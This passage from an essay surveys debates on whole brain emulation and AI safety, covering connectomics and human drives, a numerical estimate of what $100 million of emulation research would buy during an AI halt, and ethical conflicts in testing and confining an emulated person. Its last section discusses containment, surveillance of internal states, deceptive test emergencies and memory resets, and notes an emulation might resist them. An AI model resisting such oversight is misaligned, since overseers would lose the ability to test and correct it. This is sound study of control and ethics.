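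The essay's author answered that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it has not progressed far, and that successful emulation would change that. Investors seem to expect something useful. The company Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The author also pointed out that people who want emulations to rescue humanity must believe that human brains can do something important that AI still cannot. If they are right, a successful project would put that ability into a computer, where AI companies could use it.

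That reply is good, but it applies to the benefits of emulation as well as the dangers. If AI already has every important human ability, partial emulations add little danger and a complete emulation adds little help. If AI still lacks something important, both the danger and the potential benefit are larger. AI has made so much progress without brain data that the danger now looks smaller than it would have in 2011, and the case for emulation as a rescue plan looks weaker. The danger would increase if governments halted ordinary AI research but allowed brain research, because emulation projects could then become a way around the ban.

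Another commenter argued that a careful project would begin with flies and mice, which could never take over the world, and would learn most of what it needed from them. The essay's author still worried that someone else could take the emulated mouse, give it a much larger cortex, and train it. Nobody knows whether enlarging a mouse's cortex would produce anything intelligent. But researchers are likely to emulate a mouse decades before they emulate a person, and whether AI companies want it would be a useful test of the disagreement.

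### Mapping the circuits behind human drives

Byrnes mostly agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would do more harm than good. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, because he thinks it would help alignment much more than it would help anyone build AGI.

Byrnes starts by distinguishing between studying how a reinforcement learning system learns to get what it is rewarded for and studying what the rewards should be. AI companies need the first kind of knowledge to build AGI, but he thinks they can do almost entirely without the second. He thinks people's rewards come from innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion. If humans can be kind, an AI with sufficiently similar drives might be too.

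At the current rate, specialists would take centuries to characterise all the groups of neurons behind these drives. A connectome would show which groups connect to each other and to the rest of the brain, though not which ones produce compassion. Byrnes thinks this would help specialists choose the most important groups to study. He hopes that work on the methods now could lead to a basic human connectome in 2040 or 2050.

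The essay expressed concern about mapping the whole brain because the map would also include the learning machinery of the cortex. Byrnes considers the extra risk small. The cortex has a fairly uniform structure, so laboratories can learn how it works from small samples, and they have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A connectome also records a brain at one moment, so it shows what an animal has learned much better than how it learns.

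The author also objected that AI safety researchers have often justified work that sped up AI by promising that it would help alignment more, and that the results have been bad. The author added that funders can't reliably tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes replied that this history is a reason to examine each argument sceptically, but not to reject all of them in advance.

The other objection is that research on drives might be safe only because it avoids the hardest questions. A mind that can change itself might not keep the drives it started with, and the author thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding how a mind preserves them. Byrnes considers this too high a standard, because each generation hands the world to the next without this understanding. The author replies that children already have human values because they are human, whereas a new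 kind of mind would not.

Byrnes has the better argument about the risk, since a wiring map adds little to what people already know about the cortex. The benefit is less certain because his research is mainly meant for more brain-like AI than large language models, which in 2023 he did not expect to become AGI. If language models or something close to them become AGI first, engineers might have no obvious place to put an artificial human drive. They could still learn from human drives how a few simple rewards can produce something as complicated as friendship.

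### What $100 million would buy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how much donors would reduce the risk from AI by spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrived. Djbinder doesn't think emulations could matter if companies were free to keep improving AI, so the estimate assumes a worldwide halt to AI development. In this scenario, AI would already be able to do most of the remaining emulation research, and the first emulation would take about a year. The earlier spending would help only by shortening that year.

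| AGI arrives in | Spending on emulation without the extra money | Share of the total that $100 million would provide | Time that all the early research would save | Time that the $100 million would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
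| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

If AGI arrives later, early research has more time to produce something useful, but the $100 million makes up a smaller share of that research. The two effects roughly cancel, and djbinder uses 0.3 months, or about nine days.

Those nine days would matter only if the halt collapsed during them. Suppose it has the same small chance h of collapsing in each month, so the chance that it lasts at least t months is e^(−ht). If emulations would be ready after T months with the extra money and T + Δ months without it, the chance that the money makes the difference is

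V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T+Δ)) ≈ hΔ·e^(−hT).

V is small if h is very low, because the halt would last long enough anyway. It is also small if h is high, because the halt would collapse before anyone had finished an emulation. It is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the average halt lasts exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this gives

V = Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

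A halt that lasted three months on average would give about 0.2%, and so would one that lasted ten years. Djbinder settles on 0.3%, then adds three guesses: a 10% chance that emulations would provide a safety benefit that people couldn't get more cheaply, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a halt in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrived before the halt ended. The overall reduction in risk is therefore

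0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. Spending $10 million would achieve half as much, and spending $1 billion would achieve less than twice as much, because early research can save only so much time. Djbinder concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but that $1 billion almost certainly would not.

The three guesses of 10% affect the answer much more than the length of the halt, h, whose best possible value would only triple it. Replacing the guesses with 50%, 30% and 30% would make the answer 45 times as large, or about 1.4 in 10,000. The time saved matters as much as any of the guesses. Djbinder assumes that researchers can't do much useful work on the brain's slow learning rules until they have very advanced AI. If $100 million could save three months instead of nine days, the benefit would be about ten times as large.

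The calculation also doesn't cover a halt that began before AI could do most of the research. In that case emulation might take 20 years, and early spending might save one of them. V could reach 1/(e × 20), or about 1.8%, but only if the halt lasted about 20 years on average. Djbinder also leaves out any harm from partial emulations. Even a tiny chance that the research made AI more dangerous could outweigh a benefit of three in a million.

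### Testing and confining an emulated person

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers for AI developers: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Precautions against the first can easily lead to the second. Emulation makes this conflict especially severe, because the more closely a copy resembles a person, the stronger its claim to be treated as one.

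The precautions that might make an emulation safe would be serious wrongs if used on a living person. Keeping it on an isolated computer would be imprisonment, and reading its internal state would be surveillance of its thoughts. Testing it with fake emergencies would mean deceiving it, perhaps thousands of times, and restoring a saved state after each test would erase its memory of the test. To study the circuits behind fear or loneliness, researchers might have to make it afraid or lonely. These methods could also backfire, since even an emulation of a kind and patient person might start to resist after learning of them.

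The original person could agree to all of this before the scan. But the scan would kill them, and commenters on Dalrymple's plan disagreed about who would volunteer. One expected unusual people and possibly fanatics. Others suggested astronauts, mountaineers who attempt deadly climbs, and people about to die anyway. The sceptic replied that astronauts expect to come home. A project to speed up alignment research would also need volunteers brilliant at that research and unusually trustworthy, which would leave very few candidates.

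Another commenter feared that people would torture emulations. Byrnes accepted that a sadist could, but expected most emulations to do useful work, which people do better when they feel reasonably well. This incentive gives some protection to an emulated researcher with a long-term job, but much less to copies that exist only for an experiment, since their owners may learn the most from the ones that suffer.

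Emulation has one ethical advantage over other kinds of AI. Scientists know something about human brain activity during pain and distress, so they could watch for the same activity in a faithful copy and stop the experiment when it appeared. They have no comparable guide for a language model, whose internal workings are very different. Monitoring an emulation this way would work only if the activity that accompanies suffering in a brain also accompanies it in software, which many philosophers dispute.

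The owners could reduce the conflict by letting the emulation refuse tests, talk to people outside the project, and keep its memories. Each of these freedoms would also make the emulation harder to contain if it turned out to be dangerous.
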